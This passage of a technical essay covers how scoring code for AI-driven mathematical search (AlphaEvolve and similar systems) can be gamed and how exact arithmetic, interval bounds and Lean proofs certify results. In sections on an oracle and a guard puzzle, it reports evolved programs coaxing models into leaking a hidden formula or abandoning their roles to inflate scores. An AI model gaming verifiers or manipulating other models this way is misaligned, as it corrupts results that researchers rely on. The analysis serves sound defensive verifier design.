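F(x) = Σ v(n)⌊x/n⌋

never exceeds λ for any x ≥ 1, where ⌊x/n⌋ is x/n rounded down, then for large x the number of primes up to x is at least about A/λ times x/log x. Here A is minus the sum of v(n) log n / n. A program tries to make A/λ as large as possible, so missing a value of x where F is too large inflates the score.

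In principle, a finite test can check the constraint exactly, because F changes only at whole numbers and repeats with a period equal to the least common multiple of all the n with non-zero weights. In Chebyshev's example, the weights are 1 for n = 1 and 30, and −1 for n = 2, 3 and 5. The period is 30, so testing 30 whole numbers proves that F never exceeds 1, and the bound is about 0.921. But if all the n up to 100 have non-zero weights, the period can be about 7 × 10⁴⁰, and ten million samples cover almost none of it.

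A worst-case bound is easy to compute but loose. The rounding in x/n removes at most 1 − 1/n when x is a whole number, so F(x) cannot exceed the sum of |v(n)|(1 − 1/n) over the negative weights. For Chebyshev's weights this gives 1.97 instead of 1, and the score falls from 0.921 to 0.468. Missing a value of x could not inflate this score, but a search using it might reject good weights in favour of ones that suit the bound.

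AlphaEvolve scored 0.938 in a run whose prompt did not reveal the problem, while weights found in the nineteenth century score 0.9926. The prime number theorem implies that no valid weights can score above 1. A score below 1 would still require checking F, although the statement about primes would be true anyway.

An evaluator can instead demand a complete proof. *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026) describes a ShinkaEvolve run on the Korenblum constant, a number from complex analysis, with an evaluator that uses the proof checker Lean. The run started from a proof of the published bound, 0.3554, and lasted 100 generations. Of the 103 programs it evaluated, 88 passed with the same bound, 15 failed, and none proved a better one. The search mostly made cosmetic edits to the original proof and never tried to change its structure, so the absence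 of false records is only weak evidence that the evaluator would prevent them in a more aggressive search.

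## Errors and gaps in the scoring code

Stricter tolerances and finer grids reduce numerical errors, but they do not help if the verifier skips a necessary test or measures the wrong quantity. Pull request 134 in OpenEvolve's repository fixed such an error in the verifier for the 26 discs, after models had returned radii that were negative or "not a number".

### Discs that are not discs

"Not a number", or NaN, is the value that floating-point arithmetic produces when a calculation has no meaningful result. In NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, taking the square root of a negative number returns NaN with a warning, and the program keeps running. Negative radii can also come from ordinary mistakes. To fill a gap, a program might set a new disc's radius to the distance between its centre and a neighbouring disc's centre, minus the neighbour's radius. The result is negative if the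 new centre lies inside the neighbour.

Every ordering comparison with NaN is false, so NaN is neither less than 1 nor at least 1. The result of an overlap test can therefore depend on how the programmer wrote it. One version rejects two discs if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. Another accepts them only if the distance is at least that sum. The two versions agree for ordinary numbers, but if the distance or the sum is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first version accepts the discs and the second rejects them.

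Suppose a program returns 25 discs that form a valid packing and whose radii sum to 2.5, plus one faulty disc. A toy verifier tests every disc against the walls and every other disc, then adds up the radii.

| Faulty disc | "Reject if it overlaps" | "Accept only if it does not" | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (0.5, 0.5), radius NaN | passes | fails | NaN |
| Centre (NaN, NaN), radius 1,000 | passes | fails | 1,002.5 |
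| Centre (0.5, 0.5), radius −1 | passes | passes | 1.5 |

Only the disc with the NaN centre raises the score. The wall and overlap tests cannot reject it, and its radius is an ordinary number, so the program can make the sum of radii arbitrarily large. This requires both coordinates to be NaN. If only the first is NaN, the wall tests on the second still limit the radius to 0.5, although 26 such discs could overlap undetected and score 13 in total.

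A NaN radius makes the sum NaN, which can disrupt the search. Python's built-in `max` function returns NaN if NaN comes first in the list, because no later number compares as greater. NumPy's `argmax` returns the index of the first NaN, wherever it appears in the array. If a search stores NaN as its best score and replaces it only when a new score is greater, no later score will replace it.

A negative radius passes both versions of the test, because negative numbers compare normally. It cannot produce a false record when the score is the sum of the radii, because removing every disc with a negative radius increases the sum and leaves only discs that have passed the tests against the walls and one another. If the score were the total area, a disc with a radius of −1,000 would pass the same tests and add about 3.1 million.

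NaN and negative radii prompted OpenEvolve's fix. Testing for them catches the cases in the first and third rows of the table but not the second, where the radius is a positive number, so a verifier must also test the centres. It must count the discs too. If a program returns 26 centres and 27 radii, and the verifier loops over the centres but sums all the radii, the last radius adds to the score untested.

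These tests need to come before any other processing. Some verifiers first force each value into an allowed range, which can hide NaN. In Python, `min(1000.0, x)` returns 1000.0 when x is NaN, so a later test does not detect the NaN. Returning infinity as the score for malformed input is safe when lower scores are better, but it ranks that input above every valid construction when higher scores are better.

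### Two versions of one inequality

The clearest mismatch between a published formula and a verifier's code in AlphaEvolve's record concerns a variant of the convolution inequality in which the function f, defined between −1/4 and 1/4, may take negative values. Its convolution with itself, f∗f, can then be negative as well, so it matters where the absolute value goes. Georgiev and colleagues list two versions, each asking for the largest constant that works for every f:

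(a) max |f∗f(t)| ≥ C (∫f)²

(b) |max f∗f(t)| ≥ C′ (∫f)²

The absolute value in (b) has no effect unless ∫f is zero, because the integral of f∗f equals (∫f)², so the largest value of f∗f is positive. Version (b) therefore ignores negative values of f∗f, however large in magnitude, while version (a) includes them.

For example, let f be 3 on the left half of the interval and −2 on the right half. The integral of f is 1/4, and its square is 1/16. The convolution is 2.25 at t = −1/4, −3 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1/4, and is linear in between. Under (b) the score is 2.25 × 16 = 36, and under (a) it is 3 × 16 = 48. Lower scores are better, so a verifier that computes (b) gives this function too good a score if the stated problem is (a).

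A quick trial of the code could easily miss the difference, because the two scores agree for every function that is non-negative or symmetric about zero. In the symmetric case, f∗f(0) is the integral of f², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality no other value of f∗f is larger in absolute value.

The white paper of May 2025 stated version (a) and reported that a step function with 400 steps had lowered the upper bound from 1.45810 to 1.4557. Six months later, Georgiev and colleagues gave both numbers for version (b). For (a), they gave an earlier record of 1.4993 and a new bound of 1.4688. A score of 1.4557 under (a) would have been better than that new bound, so the first experiment almost certainly computed (b), and the formula in the white paper was wrong.

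The improvement is still valid because the old and new records are both for (b). But anyone who relied on the printed formula would have believed a bound for (a) that is 0.0131 lower than the later paper supports, a difference more than five times the 0.0024 improvement on (b).

Readers can settle such questions when the code is released. Google DeepMind's *Mathematical Problem Repository for AlphaEvolve* (2025) has notebooks for many but not all of the 67 problems, with the prompt and verification code for each experiment. The notebooks are useful because small slips in formulas are common. For instance, in Georgiev and colleagues' definition of the parallelograms for the Kakeya needle problem, the height of the fourth corner is given as 0 but should be 1.

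The signed inequality has since become a benchmark for other systems. *AlphaResearch* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) included it among eight problems for an agent that proposes research ideas and turns them into programs. The paper lists 1.4581 as the best human result, and the agent improved its score from 35.746 to 1.546. That is 6.0% worse than the human record if the code computes (b). If it computes (a), the right comparison is 1.4993, and the result is 3.1% worse. It is not a record for either version, because AlphaEvolve's non-negative function scores 1.5032 on both.

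A misplaced absolute value also appears in the measure that Yu and colleagues use to compare their agent with people. The printed formula divides the absolute difference between the agent's score and the human record by the record, then makes the result positive if higher scores are better and negative if lower scores are better. The agent would therefore always win on problems where higher is better, even with a worse score, and always lose on the others. On a problem about spreading 30 points over a sphere, where higher is better, the agent scored 0.6735 against a record of 0.6736. The formula gives about +0.01%, but the results table lists −0.01%, so the calculation behind the table must have left out the absolute value. The table also lists an advantage of 0.32% for the agent on the 26 discs, although the two scores beside it, 2.636 and 2.634, differ by 0.08%.

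### An oracle that gave away the answer

Some verifiers call a language model during scoring. Georgiev and colleagues tried this in two experiments that let the evolved program question other models in English. In the first, the program had to identify a hidden function. A correct answer earned 1,000 units of play money. Evaluating the function at a point cost 1 unit, and asking an "oracle", a model that knew the function, cost 10. Consulting a model that did not know the function, and running any code that model wrote, also cost 10. The game ended after five wrong answers.

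At first the programs behaved as intended. They queried the oracle about whether the function was periodic or a polynomial, collected some values, and prompted the other model to write code that would search for the exact formula. But scoring one program meant testing it on about a hundred hidden functions, with hundreds of calls to the oracle, so the mathematicians could afford only a very cheap model as the oracle. That model was instructed never to reveal the function, but certain questions led it to repeat the whole formula in its reply. The best programs were then the ones that got it to do this most quickly.

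Reading the leaked formula helped a program mainly by preventing wrong guesses, so it could continue to the hardest functions, which combined special functions such as Gamma and Lambert W. The savings on fees were smaller. An honest program that asked five questions, evaluated ten points and made one call for search code would spend 70 units. The formula could save it at most about 60 units, compared with the 1,000 it stood to earn.

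The fix was to restrict the oracle to answering "yes" or "no", and to count any other reply as "yes". This limits each answer to one bit of information, so a single reply can no longer reveal a formula. The cheap model's answers were still often wrong, particularly about complicated functions, and the other model didn't always write usable search code. The resulting programs beat those without access to language models, but were less reliable than the mathematicians had hoped.

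### Guards that could be talked out of their roles

The other experiment used the logic puzzle with three guards. One always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only when the question is about the prize behind Door A. The three doors hide $0, $100 and $110. A program may ask two yes/no questions before it opens a door, and its score is its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes. Opening a door at random wins $70 on average.

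Within minutes AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy, which is to ask a guard what they would answer if asked about a door. A liar has to lie about a lie, which gives the true answer, and the third guard's rule also leads to the truth. This wins $110 every time if the guards follow their rules. It scored only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards made mistakes on nested questions. A wrong door costs at most $110, so at least nine of the 36 trials must have failed.

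Clearer wording raised the average to $93 and then $94. AlphaEvolve then switched from clarifying the logic to manipulating the models into dropping their roles and telling the truth, and the average rose to $96, $98, $103 and $110. The small steps mean little, since a different result in one trial can shift the average by as much as $3, but the full rise from $83 to $110 is far too large to be explained by one trial.

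The final score is almost useless as a measure of how well the program solves the puzzle. If the guards kept to the rules, the liar would keep lying even when a question included an instruction to stop, so manipulative questions would work no better than plain ones. Suppose a program asks one guard whether the $110 is behind Door A and, if the answer is no, whether it is behind Door B. It wins an average of $110 from the truthful guard, $50 from the liar and $70 from the third guard, or about $77 overall. The verifier therefore gave a perfect score to a manipulative strategy worth about $77, but scored a perfect strategy at only $83.

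Georgiev and colleagues do not report a fix. Ordinary code could compute the guards' answers, but programs would then have to write their questions in a formal language, and the point of the experiment was to use English. A stronger model might follow the rules more reliably, but a long search would still select for any wording that made the model fail.

A language model does less harm if it can only reject candidates. In AlphaResearch, Yu and colleagues trained a small model on 24,445 conference submissions to predict their reviewers' ratings. The model rates each idea before the agent writes any code, and the system drops ideas with low ratings. Ordinary code then scores the programs that implement the rest. The model judged 72 of 100 later submissions correctly, so it probably discards some good ideas. But its mistakes cannot create a false record, because it cannot raise a program's score.

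### Google's advice to users

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve's customers, recommends five general checks. The first looks for forbidden names in a program's syntax tree, a representation of its code that a checker can inspect without running it. Each check targets a particular failure:

| Check | Failure it catches | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
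| Reject programs that use `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr` | Code that examines or alters the verifier while it runs | Code that reads files with Python's built-in `open`, which is not on the list |
| Compare the code outside the editable block with the original | Changes to code that should stay fixed | Any exploit inside the editable block |
| Run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs | Scores that depend on random luck | Errors that repeat exactly |
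| Look for runs that finish in microseconds | Stored answers in place of a real calculation | A stored answer after a deliberate delay |
| Keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see | Programs that the model designs around a weakness it has read about | Weaknesses that the search finds from scores alone |

The second check would have caught the program that changed the fixed code in the language-model memory study. The third also catches NaN, because NaN does not equal anything, including itself, so two identical outputs that contain it normally compare as unequal.

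Some of the checks suit software better than mathematics. A program that returns 26 stored centres and radii in a microsecond is legitimate, because the list is the construction and anyone can test it. In search mode, running a program twice is a poor check because a routine that stops after 100 seconds may reach a different construction each time. It makes more sense to save the construction and run the verifier on it twice. Hiding the scoring code gives limited protection, since AlphaEvolve exploited the triangle-density verifier even though it had not been told that its numbers described graphs.

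Google Cloud also warns that a program may exploit floating-point edge cases or leaked test data. It recommends using fixed random seeds during the search and testing the winning programs on held-out data afterwards. The held-out test is essential because a fixed seed gives the search the same sample points every time. Neither measure would have revealed the error in the signed inequality, because a verifier with the wrong formula also gives the wrong score on new data.

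Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends giving partial credit to programs that nearly meet the constraints, even when the constraints are absolute. The page on reward hacking warns that a program may score higher by breaking a constraint if the gain exceeds the penalty, and advises giving the penalty a much larger weight. A verifier can give partial credit without accepting invalid constructions by using the soft score to guide the search and a strict test to decide which constructions count as results.

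For programs that fail, Google Cloud suggests a score such as −10,000 or −100,000. This works only if every valid construction scores higher. One of the 67 problems asks for the arrangement of equal charges on a sphere with the lowest electrical energy. For 200 charges, the lowest known energy is about 18,400. If the score is minus the energy, a program that crashes and gets −10,000 beats every valid arrangement.

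The same guidance recommends computing scores with deterministic code, not a language model. In the guard puzzle, ordinary code added up the winnings, but the winnings depended on the answers of the language models playing the guards. To rule out that exploit, the advice would have to cover every model whose answers affect the score.

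## Exact arithmetic, interval bounds and formal proof

Better verifiers make exploits rarer, but a record becomes a mathematical result only when someone proves that the construction satisfies every constraint exactly. The difficulty of the proof depends mostly on what kind of numbers the construction uses. Whole numbers are easiest, because a computer can add, multiply and compare them without rounding.

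### Integer points and the kissing number

The kissing number in a given dimension is the largest number of non-overlapping unit spheres that can all touch one central unit sphere. It is 6 in the plane and 12 in three dimensions, but nobody knows its exact value in dimension 11. AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound there from 592 to 593. According to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026), agents on EinsteinArena have since raised it to 604.

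The touching spheres have their centres at distance 2 from the central one, and two of them do not overlap if their directions are at least 60 degrees apart. Computing these directions requires square roots, which usually have to be rounded. Novikov and colleagues avoid this with a lemma: if a set of points does not include the origin, and every two points are at least as far apart as the farthest point is from the origin, then the directions of the points are all at least 60 degrees apart.

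To prove it, take two of the points, x and y, with ‖x‖ ≤ ‖y‖. By assumption ‖x − y‖ ≥ ‖y‖, so

‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2x·y ≥ ‖y‖².

This gives 2x·y ≤ ‖x‖² ≤ ‖x‖‖y‖. The cosine of the angle between x and y, x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖), is therefore at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60 degrees.

In three dimensions, for example, there are 12 points with one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1. Each has squared length 2, and the smallest squared distance between any two is 2, so the kissing number is at least 12. When the coordinates are whole numbers, so are the squared lengths and squared distances, and the test involves no rounding. The points do not need to have equal lengths. AlphaEvolve's 593 points form 175,528 pairs, which a computer can check in about a second.

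The search itself did not have to use whole numbers. Georgiev and colleagues describe a version in which the loss is the sum of 2 − d over all pairs of spheres whose centres are a distance d < 2 apart. They found that when the loss was below about 10⁻²⁰, the approximate configuration could be turned into an exact one. The double-precision numbers just below 2 are 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so computing a nonzero loss this small requires more digits or a different formula.

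The conversion is simple if the spheres have some room to move, so that every distance between centres is at least 2 + δ for some δ > 0. We can multiply the coordinates by N and round them to whole numbers. In 11 dimensions, rounding moves each point by at most √11/2, or about 1.66, so the largest length is at most 2N + 1.66 and the smallest distance is at least (2 + δ)N − 3.32. The lemma applies whenever N is at least 5/δ.

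This can fail if some spheres must touch. In the plane, the centres of six discs around a central one form a regular hexagon, and no regular hexagon in the plane has whole-number coordinates. Adding a dimension solves the problem in this case, because the six rearrangements of (1, −1, 0) form a regular hexagon in space. In other cases a verifier may need exact arithmetic with numbers such as √3.

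*GigaEvo* (2025) used the same integer formulation in dimension 12 and reached the known bound of 840, but did not improve it.

Integer code can still overflow. Python's integers can grow to any size, but NumPy's usually have 64 bits and wrap around when a result is too large. The square of 2³² is 2⁶⁴, which wraps around to 0. If every coordinate is a multiple of 2³², all squared lengths and distances come out as 0. The test then compares 0 with 0, so any number of distinct points would pass.

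### Rounding inside the loop: matrix multiplication

Strassen's 1969 method, applied twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices using 49 multiplications of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a scheme that uses 48 and works for complex matrices. Each multiplication in such a scheme multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second, and each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 results. The scheme is correct if its coefficients satisfy 16³ = 4,096 equations, each setting a sum of 48 products equal to 0 or 1.

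The evolved programs looked for coefficients by gradient descent, which produces decimals that satisfy the equations only approximately. Novikov and colleagues therefore rounded every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation, and also used the prompt to ask for nearly whole values. Double precision stores small half-integers and their products exactly, so a correct scheme satisfies the equations with no error.

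A tolerance would have been dangerous here because approximate schemes can need fewer multiplications than exact ones. A simpler problem shows why. No combination of two cubes of the form (ax + by)³ equals x²y, but

((x + εy)³ − x³)/(3ε) = x²y + εxy² + ε²y³/3,

which is as close to x²y as anyone likes if ε is small enough. The coefficients grow without limit as ε shrinks. A verifier with any positive tolerance would accept two cubes, although an exact formula needs three.

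Of the 54 matrix sizes that Novikov and colleagues tried, AlphaEvolve improved the best known multiplication count for 14, matched it for 38 and fell short for two. Rounding may explain one of the failures. To multiply a 4 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 9 matrix, AlphaEvolve needed 108 multiplications, whereas A. V. Smirnov had found a scheme with 104. In the title of the paper, Smirnov asks whether that solution is "irreducibly irrational". If it is, a search restricted to half-integers could not have found it.

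### Fractions and the last sign change

When the construction is a function, a proof often depends on where a polynomial changes sign. One of the 67 problems concerns an uncertainty principle, which limits how tightly a function f and its Fourier transform f̂ can both be concentrated. Let A(f) be the distance from 0 beyond which f is never negative. The problem is to find the largest constant C such that A(f)A(f̂) ≥ C for every even function f with f(0) and f̂(0) both negative. If f equals its own transform, the product is A(f)², so any such function proves that C ≤ A(f)².

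AlphaEvolve searched among functions that are a polynomial times e^(−πx²). The exponential is always positive, so A(f) is the point where the polynomial last changes sign. If the verifier misses the last sign change, it reports a bound that is too low.

Novikov and colleagues reported improving the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. They print coefficients 0.32925, −0.01159 and −8.9216 × 10⁻⁵ for the Hermite polynomials H₀, H₄ and H₈. The accompanying text requires the terms to add up to 0 at x = 0, but these three do not, so the code probably included a fourth. Adding a suitable multiple of H₁₂ gives a bound of 0.35215, which agrees with the reported figure apart from the rounding of the coefficients.

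A small change to this polynomial would turn a good construction into an exploit. If the first coefficient is 0.3296 instead of 0.32925, the function becomes positive slightly earlier, and the bound appears to improve to 0.35209. But the function dips just below zero between x = 0.8916 and x = 0.8956, so the true bound is about 0.80. A verifier that tests a grid with spacing 0.01 would miss the dip and report a new record.

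The optimum lies where the dip just touches zero. This point is called a double root, and it is hard to handle in floating-point arithmetic. For example, the polynomial x² − 2x + 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ is negative in a short interval around x = 1. In double precision, its constant term, 1 − 10⁻¹⁷, rounds to 1, so the stored polynomial is (x − 1)², which is never negative.

For this problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast verifier in floating-point arithmetic, which they call "leaky", and a slower, more reliable one in exact rational arithmetic. They also let AlphaEvolve choose the positions of the double roots directly, using Laguerre polynomials. The bound fell from 0.32831 with six double roots to 0.321591 with 12. Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves had already announced a better bound of 0.3102.

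### Counting roots exactly

A verifier that works with fractions can use Sturm's theorem to find every point where a polynomial p changes sign. The theorem uses a list of polynomials that begins with p and its derivative p′. Each later polynomial is the remainder from dividing the second-to-last polynomial in the list by the last, with its sign reversed. The list ends when the remainder is zero. For any number x, V(x) is the number of sign changes along the list when its polynomials are evaluated at x, ignoring zeros. If a < b and p is not zero at either, p has exactly V(a) − V(b) different real roots between them.

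The function (x − 0.505)² − 0.0049², which passed a grid test in an earlier section, makes a small example. The list is

(x − 0.505)² − 0.0049², 2(x − 0.505), 0.0049².

At x = 0 the signs are +, −, +, which change twice. At x = 1 they are +, +, +, which do not change. The function therefore has two roots between 0 and 1, however close together they are. If the first polynomial were (x − 0.505)² + 0.0049², the last would be −0.0049², and the signs would change once at each end, so there would be no roots between 0 and 1.

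A polynomial can touch zero at a root without crossing it. Any such root is repeated, and the last non-zero polynomial in the list contains every repeated root of p. Dividing out the repeated factors shows which roots are crossings. Counting roots on shorter and shorter intervals then locates each crossing as precisely as necessary.

The drawback of exact arithmetic is that the fractions get longer with each division. For a polynomial of degree 25 with ten-digit coefficients, they can reach several hundred digits.

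A related problem, finding upper bounds on the density of sphere packings, needed even more care. Cohn and Elkies showed that certain functions give bounds that hold for every packing in n dimensions. The function must be at most zero beyond some distance r, and its Fourier transform must never be negative. An exploit here would therefore produce a false theorem about all packings. Georgiev and colleagues write that they "had to resort to extended precision and rational arithmetic" to define the verifier. AlphaEvolve matched Cohn and Elkies's bounds to four digits in low dimensions and improved them in some higher ones, though other researchers had already done as well or better.

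Ordinary precision fails partly because of cancellation. These functions are also built from Laguerre polynomials, whose terms alternate in sign. At x = 40, the Laguerre polynomial of degree 40 has a term of about 3 × 10²⁵, but its terms sum to less than 5 × 10⁸ in absolute value. Rounding that one term in double precision can introduce an error of about 2 × 10⁹, which is larger than the sum.

### Ranges instead of rounded numbers

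Many constructions involve logarithms, angles or square roots that cannot be written exactly as fractions. Interval arithmetic replaces each such number with a range that contains it, and every operation produces a range that contains all possible results. To allow for rounding, the programs in *Order-selection Prophet Inequality (Almost) Goes I.I.D* (2026) widen each computed range by moving each end outward to the next number the computer can store.

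Whole-number arithmetic is enough to bound a square root. For example, the largest whole number whose square is at most 2,000,000 is 1,414, so √2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026) uses this method in a verifier that relies only on integer and fraction arithmetic to decide whether to accept a certificate proposed by numerical search.

Intervals can also cover infinitely many points. If the input is the whole range from 0.50 to 0.51 and the computed output range is positive, the function is positive throughout that input range, including at points that sampling could miss. The Arb library, now part of the FLINT package, computes such output ranges for exponential and trigonometric functions. *Linear dependence of time-frequency shifts of a Schwartz function* (2026) uses it to certify a twelve-point construction in Fourier analysis.

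The ranges from interval arithmetic are often wider than necessary. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, because it treats the two copies of x as unrelated. Dividing the input into smaller pieces narrows the ranges but takes longer.

A verifier cannot determine a quantity's sign when the range computed for it includes both positive and negative numbers. The verifier in *A Counterexample to the Exact Eight-Point Angular-Energy Conjecture* (2026) stops in that case. The paper notes that agreement between decimal calculations would not prove a strict inequality, and bases its proof on exact fractions.

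Equalities are harder for interval arithmetic to handle. The centres of the two touching discs in the first section are 0.5 − 0.2 apart, and their radii add up to 0.1 + 0.2. Interval arithmetic gives a tiny range around 0.3 for each quantity, and the two ranges overlap, so it cannot confirm that the discs are disjoint apart from the point where they touch. Exact fractions can confirm this, because both quantities equal 3/10.

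AlphaEvolve contributed to a result of this kind in August 2026. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the upper bound on the exponent ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Multiplying two large n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. A theorem turns any set of parameters that satisfies a certain inequality into a bound on ω. The new version has about seven million parameters, up from 25,000. The researchers' own optimiser accounted for about 60% of the improvement, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimiser added the rest.

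The search used floating-point numbers. For the final proof, Dupont and colleagues rounded the winning parameters to fractions and replaced each logarithm with a fraction above or below it, whichever kept the inequality valid. The inequality also contains a maximum entropy, which has no simple formula, so they replaced it with an upper bound. This could make the bound on ω slightly worse but could not make it invalid.

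### When a small error proves a solution

Rounding usually preserves an inequality that has some slack, but rarely preserves an exact equation. A proof involving equations therefore has to show that a true solution exists near the computed one.

Linear equations can be solved exactly. *Lean-PEP* (2026), which turns numerical results about optimisation algorithms into proofs, has an example with nine equations in 21 unknowns. The approximate solution guides the choice of values for the free unknowns, and the program then solves for the others in exact fractions. Every equation then holds exactly, but the remaining inequalities still need an exact check.

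For other equations, even a tiny error does not by itself prove that a solution exists. The equation x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0 has no real solution, but a search that minimises the squared error (x² + 10⁻¹⁰)² would reach a loss of 10⁻²⁰ at x = 0.

The Newton–Kantorovich theorem gives a sufficient test. Suppose F(x) = 0 is a system with as many equations as unknowns, x₀ is an approximate solution, and J is the matrix of derivatives of F at x₀. J must have an inverse. Let η be the length of J⁻¹F(x₀), which is the correction that one step of Newton's method would make. Let K be a number such that J⁻¹F′ changes by at most K times the distance between any two points within 2η of x₀. If

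Kη ≤ 1/2,

then a true solution lies within 2η of x₀.

For the equation x² − 2 = 0 and x₀ = 1.4, the derivative is 2.8, so η = 0.04/2.8 = 1/70 and K = 2/2.8 = 5/7. Their product is 1/98, which proves that a solution exists within 0.029 of 1.4. For x² + 10⁻¹⁰ = 0, the product is

1/2 + 10⁻¹⁰/(2x₀²),

which is always greater than 1/2, so the test correctly fails wherever it starts. (At x₀ = 0 the derivative is zero and the test does not apply.) In a proof, η and K have to be reliable upper bounds, which interval arithmetic can provide.

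Another version, the Krawczyk test, starts with a small box around x₀. Interval arithmetic computes where a Newton-like step sends the whole box. If every point lands inside the box, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the step leaves some point unchanged, and that point is a solution.

### Touching cylinders

The seven touching cylinders are a good candidate for such a test. AlphaEvolve's loss of about 10⁻²³ is a sum of squares, so the combined error in the equations is about 3 × 10⁻¹². There are 22 free parameters and 21 equations, so fixing one parameter leaves as many unknowns as equations. If the second derivatives of the equations are no larger than about 10, the test succeeds even when J⁻¹ magnifies errors by a factor of 100,000. It would fail only if the equations were very nearly dependent.

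Georgiev and colleagues write that a rigorous proof was possible from this point but did not give one. They did not need to, because Bozóki, Lee and Rónyai had already proved that seven such cylinders exist. That work took about four months of processor time for one solution and one month for another, while AlphaEvolve found its approximate solution in two hours. These times overstate AlphaEvolve's advantage, because the earlier computations led to a proof.

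For eight cylinders, the loss never fell below 0.003. This does not prove that eight cylinders cannot all touch one another, because a better search might have found a lower loss. In principle, interval arithmetic can prove that a system has no solution by covering all possible parameters with small boxes and showing that none contains a solution. But with 26 parameters, dividing the range of each into only ten parts produces 10²⁶ boxes.

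### Spherical designs without certificates

A spherical t-design is a set of points on a sphere such that every polynomial of degree at most t has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. The aim is to use as few points as possible. On the ordinary sphere, AlphaEvolve found candidates with 198, 200, 202 and 204 points for t = 19, and with 234 and 236 for t = 21. Georgiev and colleagues say these improved on the published bounds, but they describe the points only as high-precision candidates and leave certification to future work.

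A set of points passed if its error was below 10⁻⁸. That error is a sum of squares with one term for each equation, so a single equation could still be off by almost 10⁻⁴. Divided by the 198 points, this would be an error of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ in an average. The seven cylinders satisfied their equations far more accurately.

A further reason for caution is that the system can have more equations than free parameters. For t = 19 there are 399 equations, but 198 points have only 393 free parameters once the position of the whole set is fixed, and such a system generally has no solution. If the points come in opposite pairs, however, about half of the equations hold automatically, which leaves 189 equations and 195 parameters. All the sizes that AlphaEvolve found are even, so its designs may well have this symmetry. A certificate would have to use the symmetry, for instance by treating only one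 point of each pair as unknown.

Mathematicians have used similar methods on larger designs. *Spherical designs via Brouwer fixed point theorem* (2008) starts from points that nearly form a design and proves that a true design lies close to them. *A Survey on Spherical Designs* (2026) reports interval proofs that designs with (t + 1)² points exist for every t up to 100, and later work up to t = 160. For t = 19, that is 400 points, about twice as many as AlphaEvolve used.

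According to *Spherical framelets from spherical designs* (2023), the interval method takes time proportional to t⁶, which makes it impractical for very large t. By that scaling, t = 160 should take about 350,000 times as long as t = 19. Computing time is therefore unlikely to prevent certification of AlphaEvolve's designs, though the test could still fail if the equations are nearly dependent or no true design exists nearby.

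### From a program to a Lean proof

Some constructions are formulas that cover infinitely many cases, so checking finitely many of them cannot prove that the formula always works. The finite-field Kakeya sets are the clearest example. Deep Think produced the proof, and AlphaProof formalised it in Lean.

Georgiev and colleagues first compared Deep Think's formula for the size of the sets with the actual sizes for several primes. For p = 5, the three-dimensional formula p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 gives 53, and the set printed in their paper has 53 points. Matches like this made them more confident in Deep Think's proof, but only the Lean proof covers all primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4.

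The route stopped at four dimensions. Deep Think's proof for that construction used elliptic curves, and its bound,

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16 + O(p^(3/2)),

contains an error term of unknown exact size. AlphaProof could handle only proofs whose ingredients were already in Lean's mathematical library, and this one was too hard. The mathematicians also lost their numerical check, because there was no exact formula to compare with the computed sizes. They checked the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. The case that most needed a formal proof was therefore one that the system could not formalise.

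*Lean-PEP* takes a narrower approach. Its program accepts a certificate only after exact checks and a generated Lean proof both succeed. All its proofs have a similar form, so generating them is much easier than formalising an argument about elliptic curves.

### Where to put the exact check

The cost of certainty varies enormously:

| What to check | Work involved |
|---|---|
| 593 integer points in dimension 11 | 175,528 pairs, about two million multiplications |
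| 4 × 4 matrix scheme with 48 multiplications | 4,096 equations with 48 terms each |
| Spherical t-design by intervals | Grows in proportion to t⁶ |
| Lower bound of 0.834 for Lebesgue's covering problem | 6,747,165 certificate entries, several hours to tens of hours |

The last row comes from *An exact hierarchy for Lebesgue's universal covering constant* (2026). The problem is to find the smallest area of a convex shape that can cover every planar set of diameter 1. The paper's verifier is separate from the code that generated the certificate and cannot repair a faulty entry.

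Fast checks belong inside the search loop, as in the matrix-multiplication experiments, where a false scheme could never score well. A slow check there would leave time to test far fewer candidates. If an exact check took 50 milliseconds, a 100-second search-mode routine would test only 2,000 candidates instead of two million.

Checking only the best construction at the end of a search takes the least computation. Dupont and colleagues did this for ω, where a single search run takes about five GPU hours. If the search can find exploits, the whole run may converge on an invalid construction, and the check reveals this only after the computing time has been used. This risk was small for ω, because the improvement of 0.00016 was far larger than any plausible rounding error.

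As a compromise, each routine can use the fast score while it searches, and the verifier can then apply the exact check to the one construction the routine returns. In the example above, this adds 50 milliseconds to 100 seconds, or 0.05%. An invalid construction gets no credit and never becomes the starting point for later routines. AlphaEvolve's staged evaluation suits this arrangement because only promising programs reach the slow tests. If the exact check takes minutes, the verifier can reserve it for constructions that appear to beat the current best.

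A search that runs an exact check inside its loop still needs a softer score to guide it. For disc packings, the verifier can instead repair small overlaps before the exact check, so that near-solutions pass with slightly lower scores.

### Exact answers to the wrong question

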